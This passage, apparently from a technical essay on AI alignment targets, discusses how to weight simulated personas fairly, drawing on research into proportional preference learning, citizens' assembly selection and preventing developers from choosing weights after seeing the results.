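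Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that designing weights to promote one conception of it takes the decision away from voters. A developer who chose f would be doing that. Angell and Huseby also point out that poor voters may support policies that make them poorer. Their complaint that the method ignores how much a decision affects someone seems mistaken, at least for the weights in the theorem, which are zero for anyone the decision does not affect.

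*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites training methods that aim to help people whom the model serves badly by making the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Suppose 70 per cent of a large group and 20 per cent of a small one choose the carbon tax. If the model picks the tax with probability q, it agrees with a random member of the large group with probability 0.3 + 0.4q and of the small group with probability 0.8 − 0.6q. The lower of these probabilities is highest when q is 0.5, whatever the sizes of the groups. Applied one question at a time, the rule would let a group with 1 per cent of the population turn any question into a coin toss if most of its members opposed the majority.

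A group can lose on some questions and win on others, so it makes more sense to protect it across the whole target than on each question separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. A developer could keep equal weights and add a rule that no group may do worse overall than if the model chose at random. This is easier to defend than giving some groups extra votes, because it changes nothing for groups the model already serves well enough.

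### Do equal weights give equal influence?

Counting everyone equally doesn't guarantee that each person's view has a proportional effect on the trained model, since RLHF can turn a narrow majority into a near-certain choice. Kim and colleagues point out that Nash learning, which looks for a way of answering that no alternative can beat in head-to-head votes, does the same. If two options are almost tied, it always picks the one slightly ahead, so almost half the population has no influence on the answer.

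Kim and colleagues' remedy is to make the probability of each answer at least a fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best. They infer these shares from pairwise comparisons, which usually can't determine them exactly. If half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but then nobody puts A first. They therefore work out all the shares that could have produced the data and choose a policy that suits those shares.

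The method groups people by their favourite answer, so it doesn't make a model proportional by age or religion. A developer with personas doesn't need the method's inference step, because it can ask each persona for its favourite and knows each persona's weight. For a choice between two outcomes, the proportional answer is the soft label from the simulated assembly.

Proportional answers suit questions of taste or politics better than questions of safety. If 2 per cent of the public favours something cruel, a proportional model would choose it one time in fifty. Kim and colleagues offer a setting that gradually shifts the model from proportional answers towards the option that beats all others, if one exists.

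*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) tests a way to avoid part of the conflict by training a model to answer different groups differently. The researchers generated comparisons from ratings and used the same ratings to measure how well each method served each group. The group-conditioned method did best in every group they selected. This approach can't help when one outcome affects everybody, such as whether a country has a carbon tax.

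### What real assemblies do

Organisers of citizens' assemblies face a conflict between matching the population and treating volunteers equally. They invite thousands of people at random. Typically 2 to 5 per cent volunteer, and the organisers draw the panel from these volunteers by a lottery with quotas. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and the quotas require 4 graduates and 6 others on a panel of 10. Each graduate then has a 5 per cent chance of selection, and each non-graduate has a 30 per cent chance.

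Quotas make some inequality in volunteers' chances of selection unavoidable, but Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, found far more than the quotas required. They studied ten real assemblies with quotas in four to eight categories, such as age and education. A widely used program filled each panel one person at a time, avoiding choices likely to break a quota later. In nine of the ten assemblies, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. These were mostly people with several traits that were overrepresented among the volunteers.

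The replacement method looks for a set of panels that meet the quotas and assigns each panel a probability, so that the volunteer least likely to be selected has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the second least likely, and so on. In the largest pool, where 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, the average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent. The method raised the lowest chance from at most 0.03 per cent to 2.6 per cent.

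Neither program can correct for differences between volunteers and people of the same age and education who ignored the invitation. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a commentary on the study, expresses doubt that quotas make up for an unrepresentative pool.

Some of the reasons for choosing assembly members by lottery don't apply to simulated people. Political theorists defend equal chances partly as a fair way to share the opportunity to serve, but a persona gains nothing from being drawn. The developer can also poll every persona it has made, so it needs a lottery only to save money, and it can match the quotas exactly without being unfair to anyone.

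A panel of personas can still leave out unusual combinations of traits that real people have, so a developer should check that every kind of person in the constituency has a reasonable chance of appearing. A lottery also stops organisers from choosing the members they want, and that risk is greater with personas than with volunteers. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped to prepare 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines drew the three digits that picked one. Each volunteer could look up how many of the panels they were on. A developer could likewise publish its possible panels and pick one by public draw.

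### Which disagreements do the weights represent?

A panel can match the census on age and sex and still misrepresent the disagreements that matter most for a target. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's people have low incomes and 40 per cent are religious, but the panel's figures are 20 and 60 per cent. Low-income personas choose a food subsidy over a tax cut 80 per cent of the time, and other personas 40 per cent. Religious personas choose legal assisted dying over a ban 30 per cent of the time, and other personas 80 per cent. If income and religion are unrelated, the results are as follows.

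| Variables used for weighting | Food subsidy | Assisted dying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 50% |
| Income | 56% | 50% |
| Religion | 48% | 60% |
| Income and religion | 56% | 60% |

If a developer weights a panel only by income, rich and poor people will appear in their true proportions, but religious groups may not. The population shares are facts, but choosing which ones the panel must match means judging which disagreements matter. Defining the categories also takes judgement. Someone has to decide where low income ends, and whether to count everyone who belongs to a church or only those who attend, who may be far fewer.

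Weighting by party can correct a panel's balance on many opinions at once, but only on opinions that divide the parties. If both parties have religious and secular wings, a panel with the right party shares could still be far too religious.

Using every available variable doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves some cells empty and gives a few people very large weights, and there is no official count of moral outlook to weight by. An assembly on a single issue can choose quotas relevant to that issue, but a target utility covers thousands of comparisons. If the variables changed between comparisons, different electorates would again decide different comparisons, which can produce cyclic majorities (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). The developer therefore needs one set of variables for the whole target, and should explain which disagreements it expects that set to miss.

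### Choosing the weights after seeing the votes

The panel had too few poor people and too many religious people, so a developer who wants the food subsidy to win can justify weighting by income, and one who prefers the tax cut can justify weighting by religion. Ten optional variables give 1,024 possible sets of weighting variables, even before the developer chooses categories or how to trim the weights. Most of these sets could be defended individually, so a reader who sees only the final one can't tell why the developer picked it.

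Some voting rules resist manipulation by voters, but they don't restrain a developer who decides which people to simulate. Kim and colleagues limit how often a group can get its favourite answer by misreporting its other preferences. If the group has a share w of the population, the limit is γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1. In the strictest version, a group with 10 per cent of the population can get its favourite at most 10 per cent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody gains by lying if the model follows one randomly chosen person.

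The most direct remedy is for the developer to fix its weighting choices before any persona votes. Post-stratification and raking use only the personas' traits, so the developer can publish the population, variables, categories, trimming limits and finished weights in advance. The weights implied by multilevel regression depend on the answers, so for that method the developer can publish the model and code instead.

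Publishing the weights in advance is less reassuring for a poll of simulated people than for a survey of real people. Secretly polling 2,000 real people a hundred times would be very expensive, and many people would know about it. But a company can poll personas privately overnight, find the weights that give the result it wants, and then announce them as its plan. An outside body should therefore run the final poll, with a newly drawn panel and some comparisons that the developer hasn't seen. The developer could still choose weighting variables with a predictable effect, such as income when the question is about a food subsidy.

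Reviewers with opposing interests are more likely to notice that kind of choice. Bachmann and colleagues, who want the public to decide how much weight each group gets, warn that developers could use technical arguments to override what people want. They suggest that advocacy groups and other organisations with technical expertise could represent the public. A church and a poverty charity would probably both have objected to one of the single-variable schemes above.

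Publishing results under alternative weights is useful even when nobody trusts the developer's motives. Alongside a sensitivity table, the developer could report how often each outcome wins across all the reasonable sets of weights. In the example, the food subsidy wins under two of the four sets. When the result depends this much on the choice of variables, the developer should probably record the comparison as unsettled in the target.

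### Telling users whose views they are getting

A trained model doesn't show users how much weight its answers give to different people's views. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues study a 2026 proposal for a system that would reveal more. When a user asks what they ought to do or think, the system puts the question to simulations of individuals in a chosen population. It then combines their open-ended judgements into an answer and reports whose viewpoints it reflects.

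Simulating a whole country for every question would be far too slow. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that a much smaller set of simulations can represent the population, and that the system needs to consult only a small part of that set for each question, with approximate guarantees of proportional representation. The guarantees come from research on proportional clustering. Roughly, if the system consults 20 simulations, any twentieth of the population with similar views should have one whose views are fairly close to theirs, but smaller groups may have none. In their tests, the method balanced representation and computation better than simpler methods did.

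With this design, a developer doesn't have to build one set of weights permanently into the model. A user who learns that an answer reflects mostly urban views could ask for a different public, and a critic could compare the two answers. But the report describes only the people the system meant to simulate. If the simulated farmers don't think like real farmers, a label saying the answer includes farmers' views would give users false confidence. The language model that writes the final answer could also soften or drop an opinion that the simulated people expressed, so users should also be able to read the individual judgements.
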